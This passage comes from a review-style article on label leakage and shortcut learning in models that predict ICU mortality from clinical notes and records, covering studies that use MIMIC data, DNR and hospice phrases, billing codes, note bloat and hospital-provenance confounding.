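In their other example, the estimate changed at hour 45, when a nursing note arrived that contained "dnr" and a request to allow a natural death. *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in a Tertiary-Care Intensive Care Unit*, a study from Saudi Arabia, shows why a model would learn this abbreviation. In that study, 82.4% of patients with such an order died in hospital, compared with 18.1% of those without one. About 40% of the patients who died had an order, compared with 3% of the survivors. Under the assumptions of the earlier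 calculation, including these orders would raise a model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.86, provided the model made its forecast after the doctors had written them.

Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what drives a model's predictions. In the passage about the switch to comfort care, the network gave the most weight to the placeholders that replace names in MIMIC rather than to the words "comfort measures only". It also gave weight to the passage recording the do-not-resuscitate order, but its estimated risk of death did not rise at that point.

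Husmann and colleagues also added the types of note one at a time. Nursing notes accounted for nearly all the improvement in the hourly forecasts, while doctors' notes made almost no difference. Adding only nursing notes raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, from 0.317 to 0.392. The team concluded that nurses describe aspects of the patient's state that are missing from the numerical data, whereas doctors mostly summarise those data. That is plausible, but both of their worked examples depend on nursing notes about resuscitation or death, so part of the improvement could come from nurses recording decisions. The team did not count how often this happened. They kept discharge summaries but dated them to the end of the day, so the invented patient's summary would arrive 13 hours after her death instead of 11 hours before it.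 Discharge summaries dated this way did not improve the hourly forecasts.

Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality*, took much less from the text. They used a program that looks up adjectives and adverbs in a general English dictionary and scores each note's tone from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They averaged the scores over a patient's first admission and predicted death within 30 days of admission. Their baseline model used sex, type of ICU and SAPS-II, a severity score based on age, vital signs, laboratory results and chronic conditions during the first day in the ICU. Adding the average tone score and a similar score for subjectivity raised the model's AUROC from 0.809 to 0.819.

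Such a program is unlikely to capture the full meaning of a comfort care order. One sample note reports that a patient's family is aware of his "grim condition" and has asked for comfort measures only. The program scored "aware" at 0.25, "grim" at −1 and "only" at 0, and averaged them to −0.25. It ignored "comfort measures", but the decision could still affect the score because a nurse writing about it may well use gloomier adjectives.

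Waudby-Smith and colleagues also left out notes from the last 12 hours before a death. For the invented patient, this removes the "comfort measures only" note at hour 90 but keeps any account of the family meeting at hour 76. It also makes the observation window depend on the outcome, because survivors' notes are kept up to the day they go home. Sherman and colleagues warned about this fault. Leakage is possible here, but the gain of only 0.01 suggests that it had little effect.

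### Notes from the first day or two

A fixed early window excludes most of what staff write near the end of a stay. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which uses structured records, treats scores from whole stays as inflated by comfort care orders and withdrawal of treatment. It calls a 48-hour window "leakage-safe", but that term is too strong because the window can still include end-of-life care for patients who die soon after it closes, such as at hour 50.

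Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020), in *ISeeU2*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-III nursing notes from the first 48 hours of 16,970 ICU stays. The AUROC was 0.863, or 0.816 with notes from only the first 24 hours, compared with 0.745 for the SAPS-II severity score. Only the 24-hour figure can be compared fairly with SAPS-II, which uses no data from the second day.

The extra day of notes added 0.047, and the reason is unclear. Every patient in the study stayed longer than 48 hours, so at hour 24 the nearest death was at least a day away, while at hour 48 it could be minutes away. Some of the gain must come from ordinary medical information, since a patient who needs less oxygen on the second day than on the first is probably recovering. But if a man's family agrees to comfort care at hour 40 and he dies at hour 52, the 48-hour model can use that decision to predict his death, while the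 24-hour model has to predict it from how ill he is.

The network's length limit probably made the latest notes more important. It accepted 500 words per patient, and Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez removed the beginning of longer texts. The median patient had 952 words of nursing notes, so for many patients the 48-hour model had later text than the 24-hour model but not much more of it.

To find the influential words, the pair approximated Shapley values, which measure a word's average effect on the prediction when it is added to different subsets of the other words. They showed results for a few randomly chosen patients, including one with stomach bleeding. The network treated a positive test for blood in the stool as evidence for death, which makes sense. It treated "melena" (black stool caused by bleeding) as evidence for survival, because the nurse had written that there was none. It also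 gave weight to "pt", the abbreviation for "patient", for no apparent reason. None of the words they discuss is an outcome phrase or a care-decision phrase, but they examined too few patients to rule out that the network used such phrases.

Patients who died had longer nursing notes, averaging 1,431 words against 1,233 for survivors. The program padded shorter notes with blank characters, and the network counted most of these blanks as evidence for survival. It had learned that nurses write less about patients who recover. This documentation artefact is a shortcut but not label leakage. If a hospital introduced longer note templates, the network would predict a higher risk of death for all its patients.

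Leaving a gap between the notes and the death can weaken the effect of late decisions. Hashir and Sawhney (2019), in *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes*, used windows of 12, 24 and 48 hours and excluded everyone who died within 72 hours of entering the ICU. A model of the notes still did better than severity scores and a model of 17 physiological measurements from the same hours, so the value of notes does not depend entirely on patients who are about to die. However, a do-not-resuscitate order can precede a death by much more than a day, and Hashir and Sawhney acknowledge that they could not tell which parts of the notes affected the predictions. A hospital also could not apply their exclusion, because it would need to know in advance who will die within 72 hours.

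Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) give the most reassuring list of words in *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission*. They used all MIMIC-III notes from the first 24 hours in hospital except discharge summaries, and excluded patients who died in that time. A logistic regression on words and two-word phrases had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 for death by the end of the second day, depending on vocabulary size, and 0.82 for death within 30 days of admission.

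The terms that most raised the predicted risk included "herniation" (here probably of the brain), "unresponsive", "metastatic", "infarct" and "hemorrhage". The terms that lowered it included "normal", "unremarkable" and "weaned", which usually refers to taking a patient off a ventilator. These words mostly describe illness and recovery. An exception is "sob reason", which remained important for predicting later deaths. It probably comes from a radiology form on which "SOB", for shortness of breath, precedes the heading "Reason for this examination".

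Mahbub and colleagues took their death labels from a MIMIC field that covers only deaths in hospital. A patient who went to a hospice on day 5 and died there on day 10 would count as a survivor, so the word "hospice" could even have become a sign of survival.

The table compares these studies. "Shown" means that researchers identified text that the model used and that revealed the outcome. "Likely" means that the study's design almost certainly let such text into the model's input. "Possible" means that nothing rules out such text.

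| Study | Patients or stays | Deaths | Notes | Window | AUROC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grnarova and colleagues | 31,244 | 13.8% in hospital | All but discharge summaries | Whole stay | 0.963 | Likely |
| Husmann and colleagues | 6,215 (test set) | Within 24 hours, for 1.8% of hourly forecasts | All but the last note, with vital signs and laboratory results | Up to each forecast | 0.922 | Shown in one patient |
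| Waudby-Smith and colleagues | 27,477 | 11.0% within 30 days | Nursing, with SAPS-II | Whole stay, less the 12 hours before a death | 0.819 | Possible |
| Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez | 16,970 | 9.8% | Nursing | 48 hours | 0.863 | Possible |
| Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez | 16,970 | 9.8% | Nursing | 24 hours | 0.816 | Possible |
| Mahbub and colleagues | 33,740 | 11.5% in hospital within 30 days | All but discharge summaries | 24 hours | 0.82 | Possible |

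Two quite different methods reach about 0.82 with one day of notes, while even the topic model reaches 0.93 with notes from the whole stay. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could the additional medical facts in a week of notes and the differences in how the studies chose their patients.

### "Hospice" and deaths after discharge

Zijiang Yang (2026), in *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes*, studied 6,365 MIMIC-III patients with kidney failure and left out those who had died in hospital. The notes, which included discharge summaries, were therefore unlikely to state the outcome. For each patient, Yang counted the 400 most common words and predicted survival for periods from 15 days to a year after discharge.

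For 30-day mortality, adding word counts from the notes raised the AUROC of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, from 0.59 to 0.68. The initial AUROC was very low because the model without notes had only eight basic inputs, such as age, insurance and religion. In a related tree-based model, the most important of these were age, speaking English and being Catholic. With the notes added, that model's three most important inputs were "hospice", age and "dnr".

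"Hospice" is a care-decision phrase and doesn't mean that a patient is certain to die soon. Of the patients with the word in their notes, 36.67% were alive 30 days after discharge and 10.25% after a year. In the broader group that Grnarova and colleagues studied, about 4% of the patients who left hospital alive died within 30 days. A word count also cannot show whether a patient is going to a hospice or the family has refused it.

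A hypothetical example shows that this word could account for the entire gain. Suppose 120 of 1,000 patients die within 30 days, and "hospice" appears in the notes of 30 who die and 18 who survive. Then 37.5% of the patients with the word in their notes survive, which is close to the real figure. If a model with an AUROC of 0.59 moves all 48 of these patients to the top of its ranking, the earlier formula gives a new AUROC of 0.68, as Yang reported. The real counts may be different, and the other 399 words presumably contributed something. But the result is compatible with a model that learned little from the notes beyond which patients already had a hospice plan.

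Whether that counts as leakage depends on the model's purpose, as with other phrases about care decisions. The word doesn't help a hospital find patients who need a conversation about end-of-life care, because patients with a hospice plan have already had one.

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Mortality Prediction* describes a model with a similar purpose, although not for intensive care. Its developers wanted to select patients with dementia for earlier palliative care. In their model of death within two years, the most predictive group of words, which they labelled "palliative and end-of-life care", included "hospice", "comfort", "DNR" and "CMO" (comfort measures only). So the strongest signal came from notes about the kind of care that the model was supposed to bring forward. The model could still be useful for patients whose notes do not yet mention such care,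 but its developers would have to test it on those patients.

### A model that used discharge summaries

In *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*, Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues (2026) used structured data and discharge summaries to predict death in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. The AUROC of a random forest rose from 0.907 with structured data to 0.940 after they added severity scores and information from the summaries. In the abstract, they attribute the improvement partly to "admission notes", but every note in the study is a discharge summary.

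This looks like a plain case of leakage, but the details make it doubtful that leaked text produced the gain.

The team gave BERT, a general-purpose language encoder, only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each summary. Discharge summaries for the kidney patients Yang studied averaged 1,623 tokens. Discharge summaries usually begin with the patient's history and give the condition at discharge near the end, so in many cases BERT probably never received the word "expired".

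The random forest received even less information. Falcone and colleagues compressed BERT's output, sorted the summaries into four clusters of similar texts, and gave the forest only each summary's cluster number.

| Cluster | Summaries | Deaths | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 6.9% | Standard wording and prescriptions |
| 1 | 208 | 7.2% | Acute care and surgery |
| 2 | 221 | 8.1% | Heart and lung problems, diagnostic tests |
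| 3 | 387 | 4.4% | Chest and heart-valve surgery |

The clusters do not separate summaries that report a death from the others, since no cluster consists largely of patients who died. Death rates range only from 4.4% to 8.1%, and ranking all 918 admissions by the death rate of their cluster gives an AUROC of about 0.57, barely better than chance. Planned admissions could also explain the lower rate in cluster 3 without any label leakage, because many patients come to hospital for heart-valve surgery that was scheduled in advance.

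The team's own attribution analysis supports the same conclusion. They used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and found that the cluster number accounted for 5% of the total attribution and the structured data for the rest.

The severity scores are a more likely source of the gain. Falcone and colleagues added four of them at the same time as the text: SAPS-II, two scores of organ failure, and the Charlson index of chronic disease. They did not report a model with the scores but without the text, or the reverse, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Running the random forest again without the cluster number would have shown this.

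The gain may also be partly chance. The team describes a test set of 300 patients, 24 of whom died. Each death accounts for 1/24 of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC, so moving one patient who died from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the AUROC by 0.042, more than the entire improvement.

The published scores do not fit that test set, either. The model's sensitivity (the share of survivors it classified correctly) was 0.887, and its specificity (the share of deaths it classified correctly) was 0.878. If 92% of the patients survived, its precision for survivors should be about 0.99, but the team reports 0.925. That figure would fit a test set in which more than a third of the patients died. The team rebalanced the training data to include more deaths, and perhaps the data behind these scores were rebalanced too.

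Leakage through the structured data is at least as plausible as leakage through the text. The study has no early observation window, so averages of blood pressure or heart rate may include a patient's last hours, and the Charlson index uses diagnosis codes assigned after discharge. Both 0.907 and 0.940 could therefore be too high for reasons unrelated to the notes.

Falcone and colleagues call their study retrospective and hope the approach will support early-warning systems in the ICU. Even if the discharge summaries did not leak the outcome, the approach could not do this in its present form, because a patient still in the ICU has no discharge summary.

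## How much leakage raises test scores, and how common it is

To measure how much leakage raises a score, researchers have to run the same model on the same patients twice, once with the leaked information and once without it. Few teams that predict death from ICU notes have done this. The strongest measurements and the best count of studies at risk of leakage both use structured records. They are still informative about notes, partly because hospitals produce some structured data by reading the notes.

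### Predicting death from billing codes

After a patient leaves hospital, professional coders translate the stay into standard diagnosis codes, mainly for billing. Ramadan and colleagues trained three common types of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, with no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They used 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. On test patients, the AUROC was 0.976 for a logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and 0.971 for a random forest. They point out that these AUROCs are higher than those of published models that had many other inputs from the same database.

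The table lists the five leading codes in each model, with odds ratios for the logistic regression.

| Rank | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bleeding around the brain with deep coma (390) | Palliative care | Do not resuscitate |
| 2 | Cardiac arrest (220) | Do not resuscitate | Acute respiratory failure |
| 3 | Brain death (113) | Septic shock | Cardiac arrest |
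| 4 | Palliative care (98) | Acute respiratory failure | Palliative care |
| 5 | Transient visual loss (96) | Acidosis | Shoulder-blade fracture |

The code for brain death has an odds ratio of 98, enough to raise a 2% risk of death to 67%. Brain death is a form of death, so the code is almost equivalent to the label. However, it probably did little for the AUROC. An odds ratio measures how strongly a code is associated with death, not how many patients have it, and the wide 95% confidence interval (13 to 948) suggests very few cases. In Ramadan and colleagues' full rankings, the code is missing from the top 20 in both tree-based models, while the codes for palliative care and "do not resuscitate" are near the top in both. Those two codes correspond to care-decision phrases in notes, so a developer who deleted only the outcome phrases would leave in the equivalent of the most useful codes.

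XGBoost also ranked superficial injury of the cornea, a scratch on the surface of the eye, surprisingly high, at 17th. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians who document such a minor injury are probably looking after a stable patient, so the code signals a low risk of death. In that case the model had learned a shortcut from documentation habits, since the injury itself doesn't lower the risk. But the ranking doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk. Deeply sedated patients can also injure their corneas, because their eyes may not close fully, and for them the code would point to severe illness. The high rank could also be due to chance. XGBoost's default measure of importance averages over the places where the model uses a code, so a rare code used only once or twice can rank high. That might explain the shoulder-blade fracture too.

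The codes are relevant to clinical notes because coders base them on those notes. According to the MIMIC-IV documentation that Ramadan and colleagues cite, trained professionals decide on the diagnoses after reviewing the signed notes. A coder working on the invented patient's stay would find "comfort measures only" in the nursing notes and add the code for palliative care. A model that reads all her notes has nearly everything the coder had, plus the word "expired" in the discharge summary.

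The notes from her first 24 hours contain neither the phrase nor the code. The experiment is therefore a good warning about models that read discharge summaries or notes from the whole stay, but much weaker evidence about models that read only early notes.

The 0.97 also doesn't show how much leakage inflated the score, because Ramadan and colleagues had no matching model limited to codes that staff would have known in time. They could not have built one from the same codes, since MIMIC does not record when anyone assigned or revised them. Some of the 0.97 must be legitimate. Doctors know about a broken hip or long-standing diabetes when the patient arrives, and where 98% of admissions end in survival, even those diagnoses would put many pairs of patients in the right order.

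*EHR2Trace* (2026), which describes a system for building auditable patient histories, comes closer to the missing comparison. Its researchers trained the same kind of logistic regression on 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients, each with a stay of at least 72 hours, under different rules about when a code enters the history. One rule admits a code only once it would have been available, and another backdates it. Performance fell when the training and test histories followed different rules, whichever rule was used for training. So a developer who trains on backdated records gets a test score that is too high and a model whose weights are fitted to records no hospital will have at the time of the forecast.

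### The whole stay against the first 48 hours

Another way to estimate the effect of leakage is to compare an early observation window with the complete record. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* makes this comparison in three databases of structured records: MIMIC-IV, eICU (ICU stays in 208 US hospitals) and INSPECT (mostly long-term records from one centre). The researchers turned each record into a sequence of events, such as a high troponin result or a dose of a sedative, and predicted death with logistic regression.

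They gave the regression three versions of the same events. The first was a count of each type of event. The second, called dense, was the average of the 384 numbers a neural network uses internally to represent each event. The third, called sparse, came from another network that converts those numbers into 3,072 features and keeps only the 16 strongest for each event. The table gives the AUROCs.

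| Database | Part of the record | Event counts | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.827 | 0.880 | 0.871 |
| eICU | Whole stay | 0.855 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.864 | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| MIMIC-IV | Whole stay | 0.945 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| INSPECT | First year, for deaths by year three | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.697 |
| INSPECT | Whole record | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.929 |

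The researchers label the whole-record results as contaminated by events near the end of the stay. An AUROC of 0.998 means that when the model compares a patient who died with one who survived, it gives the survivor the higher risk in only one pair in 500, which no forecast of death achieves without leakage.

The 0.998 may have a simpler explanation. The list of possible events includes death itself, and the researchers report removing this event from the counts but do not mention removing it from the dense and sparse versions. If it stayed in, the scores in those two columns mainly show that the model can detect a recorded death, which would be the same kind of leakage in structured data as leaving "expired" in the notes.

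The event counts are the safer comparison, and with them the whole stay adds much less, 0.028 in eICU and 0.081 in MIMIC-IV. Even these differences are not all leakage, because a longer record also contains more legitimate information about how the patient responded to treatment. In *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes*, Hashir and Sawhney excluded everyone who died in the first 72 hours, yet their AUROC still rose from 0.836 with 12 hours of notes to 0.868 with 24 hours and 0.889 with 48. Ordinary medical facts could therefore easily produce a rise of 0.028. The 0.081 in MIMIC-IV is harder to explain that way, but the study that reported it gives no way to tell how much is leakage.

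Even the 48-hour figures might be too high, because the researchers cut each record at hour 48 but do not describe excluding patients who had already died by then. Those patients' records would be complete, including any comfort care order and possibly the death event. The INSPECT comparison includes too few deaths to be conclusive, with 41 in the first-year analysis and 53 in the whole-record analysis.

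The sparse version beat the dense one in all three databases when given whole records, but with the restricted windows it lost in all three, and in MIMIC-IV it did worse than a simple count of events. A team that chose between them by whole-stay scores would have chosen the worse one for early forecasts. The researchers attribute the reversal to keeping only the strongest features, which preserves distinct events but discards finer gradations. A single decisive event, such as a comfort care order, would stand out in the sparse version, while the gradual changes that matter at hour 48 would be lost. The earlier AUROC calculation showed that leakage can shrink the differences between methods, and here it may have reversed them.

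### Taking out one leaked input

A cleaner test removes a known leak and changes nothing else. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did this with survey answers rather than hospital records. Ten models that screen people for heart disease all had AUROCs of about 0.89. When the researchers removed two inputs that exist only because someone has already been diagnosed, every model's AUROC fell by about 0.05, and the ten stayed within 0.005 of one another. The two inputs, rather than better methods, accounted for the high scores in earlier work.

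The closest hospital example is the event-graph model in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, whose previous version used each patient's total length of ICU stay as an input. All the patients stayed at least 48 hours, and among them longer stays were associated with death. Without this input, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834 in the main version of the model and from 0.840 to 0.820 in a simpler one.

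The researchers could not isolate the effect of the leak, because the corrected runs also rescaled the inputs that describe the patient and the visit. They write that the comparison "bounds rather than isolates" the effect, but it doesn't seem to bound it either, because they did not test the rescaling separately. Rescaling often helps a neural network to train. If it helped here, the leak raised the score by more than 0.02, and if it hurt, by less.

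The table sets these two results beside two sepsis studies discussed earlier, by Tang and colleagues and by Kamran and colleagues.

| Prediction | What the score depended on | AUROC with it | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after 48 hours in the ICU | Total length of stay | 0.853 | 0.834 |
| Heart disease, from a survey | Two inputs that follow a diagnosis | 0.891–0.893 | 0.840–0.844 |
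| Sepsis in children | Detecting the length of the record | 0.936 | 0.782 |
| Sepsis in adults | Forecasts made after the patient met the criteria | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The drops in test score range from 0.02 to 0.25, so readers can't apply a standard correction to a suspicious score. The size of the drop depends largely on how closely the leaked information follows the label. Total length of stay is an ambiguous clue, because a patient can leave the ICU after three days by recovering or by dying. A child's record that stopped at the onset of sepsis was a far better clue. In notes, "expired" is a strong clue, while a phrase such as "hospital day 12" is a weak one.

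The comparison of chart time and store time in *EarlyDx* is the closest match to these measurements for hospital text among the studies discussed so far. But it mixes radiology reports with laboratory results, and it concerns late filing rather than phrases about death or discharge.

Other errors in a study can also matter more than leakage. When the event-graph researchers checked their earlier work, they found they had compared their model with a badly built logistic regression, which had an AUROC of 0.769. A properly built one reached 0.870 on the new study's internal test set. The patients were not exactly the same, but the weak baseline seems to have done more than the leak to make the original model look good.

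### How many studies are affected

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed published prediction models that used MIMIC. In November 2024 they searched Google Scholar, sorted the results by citations per year, and went down the list until they had 50 studies of MIMIC-III and 50 of MIMIC-IV. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

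The 40% figure is high, particularly for well-cited papers on a well-documented database, but it is the share of studies that used the codes, not the share with badly inflated scores. A study that used the codes only to note which patients had diabetes would count, although doctors usually know about diabetes on admission and the effect on the AUROC might be negligible. The count also misses leaks that do not involve diagnosis codes, such as the total length of stay in the event-graph model or a discharge summary. The share of studies with inflated scores could therefore be higher or lower than 40%. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in research on private hospital data, but they say they have no evidence for this.

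A narrower review found an even higher proportion. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* judged 12 of 13 reports to be at high risk of bias because of their inputs, mostly due to temporal leakage. Seven final models used the total time that the catheter was in place, which nobody knows on the day of insertion. In one study, this was 21 days for infected patients and 7 for the others. A catheter left in for longer gives bacteria more opportunity to cause an infection, so such gaps don't confirm the reviewers' claim that catheter time built up after the infection. Either way, a forecast made at insertion can't legitimately use total catheter time, though a model that updated its forecast every day could use the number of days so far.

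No comparable count seems to exist for models trained on clinical notes. *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models* (Seinen, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022) systematically reviewed 126 studies published up to March 2021, covering 145 prediction problems, but did not assess leakage. The reviewers measured quality by how well each study followed a reporting checklist, and judged all 126 to be good enough. A study can score well on such a checklist and still have leakage, for example if it clearly describes a model that predicts death in hospital from discharge summaries, which are written after the outcome is known.

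What the reviewers did record suggests that a count would be difficult to make from the published papers.

| Reported by the studies | Prediction problems (of 145) |
|---|---|
| No observation window | 18 (12%) |
| No specific type of text | 68 (47%) |
| Which inputs mattered most overall | 64 (44%) |
| Which inputs mattered for a single patient | 9 (6%) |

For nearly half the problems, the reported type of text does not show whether the input included discharge summaries. More than half have no overall list of influential words, where "hospice" or "expired" might have appeared. The review also found that 15% of the observation windows covered the entire admission or visit. This figure does not measure leakage either, because many of those models predicted something in the months after discharge, when data from the whole stay are legitimately available.

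The gap also affects the review's main conclusion. Seinen and colleagues pooled the studies that compared models with and without text, and found that adding text to structured data improved the AUROC on average. They took this as evidence that notes contain valuable information, which is surely true in part. But if some of the notes recorded care decisions or outcomes, the studies that used them would also have raised the average, and the review provides no way to separate the two effects.

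More recent papers on clinical notes include opinions about how common leakage is, but no counts. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) calls leakage "especially acute" in models that read notes.

Even a study about preventing leakage can have a doubtful observation window. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* describes a model that predicted whether 1,251 surgical patients would go home the day after their operation. For patients who did, the study kept only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. Applied as written, this rule gives the model notes from days 0 to 3 for a patient who left on day 5. A note that mentions the second day after surgery can come only from a patient who stayed longer,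 so the model could learn the answer from the date. Reviewers who checked only whether late notes and discharge wording had been removed would count this study as safe.

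## Shortcuts from writing habits, hospitals and patient traits

A model can also go wrong on notes that staff wrote on time and that don't mention the outcome. Doctors paste old text into new notes, hospitals develop their own vocabulary, and a patient's history may mention habits that a model wrongly connects with a diagnosis.

### Copied and templated text

Suppose a doctor writes on Monday that a patient needs a drug to support his blood pressure, and pastes the sentence into every daily note until Friday, even though staff stop the drug on Tuesday. A word-count model adds the sentence's weight to the patient's score five times. If its words have a combined weight of 0.3, one copy multiplies the odds of death by 1.35, and five copies multiply them by 4.5. If the doctor had written each note afresh, the model would have given the same patient a much lower estimate. Copies can also mislead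 a model with a length limit by taking up space that newer findings could have filled.

Much of the text in clinical notes is copied. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient progress notes whose writers typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% and inserted 36% from templates. Outpatient notes grew 60% longer between 2009 and 2018, according to *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. By 2018, more than half of the median note was identical to the patient's previous note in 38 of 46 specialties. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so current notes may well contain more copied text than the notes in most published experiments.

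Liu and colleagues (2022), in *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, tested how repeated text affects four predictions from MIMIC-III notes: death in hospital, remaining length of stay, readmission within 30 days, and diagnosis-related group (a billing category). They trained neural networks on the original notes and on two versions with less repetition. File names in their published code, *Deduplicate EHR notes for downstream tasks*, suggest that one version drops whole notes that closely resemble another note and the other drops repeated lines.

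Removing the repetition usually did little harm, and in some settings the networks did significantly better without it. Liu and colleagues also added duplicate notes to the input of trained networks, which turned some correct predictions into wrong ones. Because a duplicate contains no new information about the patient, the networks must have responded to the repetition itself or to the loss of other text that the copies pushed past a length limit.

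Cahoon and colleagues built a tool, TRACE, that removes templated text as well as copies. Epic's medical records software stores which templates and earlier notes went into each new note, and TRACE looks for matching passages of at least 50 characters. It deletes the templated passages and keeps the first instance of each copied one. For the patient on the blood pressure drug, it would keep Monday's sentence and delete the other four. MIMIC-III doesn't include this source information, so for that dataset TRACE treats a sentence or paragraph as templated if it appears in the notes of more than five patients.

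TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients. The team then compared predictions from the original and shortened notes for five-year survival after a liver transplant, heavy bleeding after childbirth, and readmission within 30 days. The F1 score changed by between −0.011 and +0.018. The removed text therefore contributes very little to the score, at least when the test notes come from the same hospitals as the training notes. The team did not test whether training on shortened notes produces models that work better at other hospitals, where a shortcut based on templates would hurt predictions.

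TRACE would delete the stock phrase used by the invented nurses who look after the sickest patients, if it was long enough. "Comfort measures only" is too short to trigger the rule by itself. Physicians who reviewed samples of the removed text judged that clinicians had written only 0.3% to 6.6% of it themselves. But the tool could still delete useful facts, because a long template sentence can record a real finding, such as that a patient cannot walk without help, even if nobody typed it.

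### Learning which hospital wrote a note

Most studies in the review *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning* used notes only from the researchers' own institutions. The review warns that style and structure vary greatly between institutions, so a model may adapt to one institution's peculiarities. Combining notes from several hospitals to avoid this creates a new shortcut if the label is more common at one hospital than at another. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this confounding by provenance.

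Ding and colleagues used 4,405 social history sections, the part of a note that covers a patient's work, living situation and use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. Medical students had already marked past or current drug abuse in 41.1% of the 2,528 sections from the University of Washington and 19.8% of the 1,877 from MIMIC-III. The Washington patients had chronic pain, and the MIMIC patients were in intensive care. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two sets of notes were sampled.

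A Washington section therefore has nearly three times the odds of being positive. A classifier can improve its score by giving positive weight to any word that Washington doctors use more often, such as a local abbreviation, even if the word is unrelated to drugs. If the classifier is used on notes where the two hospitals have similar rates, those weights produce false positives for Washington and missed cases for MIMIC.

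The correction, called backdoor adjustment, comes from causal inference. During training, the researchers add the hospital as an input to a logistic regression, alongside the text. The hospital's weight can then account for the difference in rates, so less of that difference is spread across the weights of local vocabulary. They also multiply the hospital input by 10. Training penalises large weights, and an input ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so the model relies on it more readily.

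When the model classifies a new note, the program ignores where the note came from. It calculates the probability of drug abuse once as if the note were from Washington and once as if it were from MIMIC. It then averages the two, weighting each by that hospital's share of the training notes:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ is the label and $z$ is the hospital. Suppose a note would get 0.60 as a Washington note and 0.30 as a MIMIC note, and each hospital supplied half of the training set. The result is their average, 0.45, whichever hospital wrote the note.

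To test this, Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on samples in which 50% of Washington notes and 20% of MIMIC notes were positive. They then changed the two rates in the test set while keeping the overall rate constant. As positive notes shifted towards MIMIC, the ordinary classifier got worse. The adjusted one beat it by 0.02 to 0.04 in the area under the precision-recall curve when both used simple indicators of which words appear in a note, and by 0.04 to 0.06 when both used embeddings (lists of numbers from a neural network that represent a text's meaning). But when positive notes shifted even further towards Washington, the ordinary classifier was ahead by 0.01 to 0.02.

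A shortcut should produce this reversal, though the researchers treat it as an open question about when the method applies. As long as Washington notes are more likely to be positive, a model that recognises them has an advantage over one that ignores the cue. The adjustment protects against a change in the hospitals' rates, but slightly lowers the score if the difference between them persists or grows. A random split keeps the rates the same in the training and test data, so it will tend to make the unadjusted model look better.

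The method requires a known source for every training note, and it doesn't correct for the unfamiliar vocabulary of a third hospital. The sources can also be different services within one institution. Ding and colleagues mention that the same adjustment reduced confounding among such notes in their earlier work on finding records of goals-of-care discussions.

### Rewriting notes in another clinician's style

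Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain doctors, so even within one hospital a model might learn to recognise a cardiologist's phrasing and infer heart disease from it. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) try to break this link by adding to the training data estimates of what other clinicians would have written about the same patient. If every patient appears in every clinician's style, style no longer predicts the diagnosis.

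Nobody can observe these alternative notes, so the method depends on a causal assumption:

$$X(c) \perp C \mid M$$

$X(c)$ is the note that clinician $c$ would write about a patient, $C$ is the clinician who actually wrote it, and $M$ is other recorded data, here the patient's medications, laboratory results and vital signs. The assumption is that among patients with the same $M$, $C$ is unrelated to $X(c)$ for any clinician $c$.

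Feder and colleagues give the example of a clinician who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes down the reading. A language model that imitates this clinician without access to the patient's measurements may make up a high reading, because it has learned a fact about the patients as part of the clinician's style. Matching patients on their measurements should prevent this error, but it will not help if the hospital assigns doctors based on something the measurements don't capture, such as how ill a patient looks.

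The paper describes two ways to estimate the missing notes. In the first, a large language model receives a note and another clinician's notes on similar patients, then rewrites the original note in that clinician's style. The second uses difference-in-differences, a method from economics, to change embeddings without producing text. The main clinical results come from this second method.

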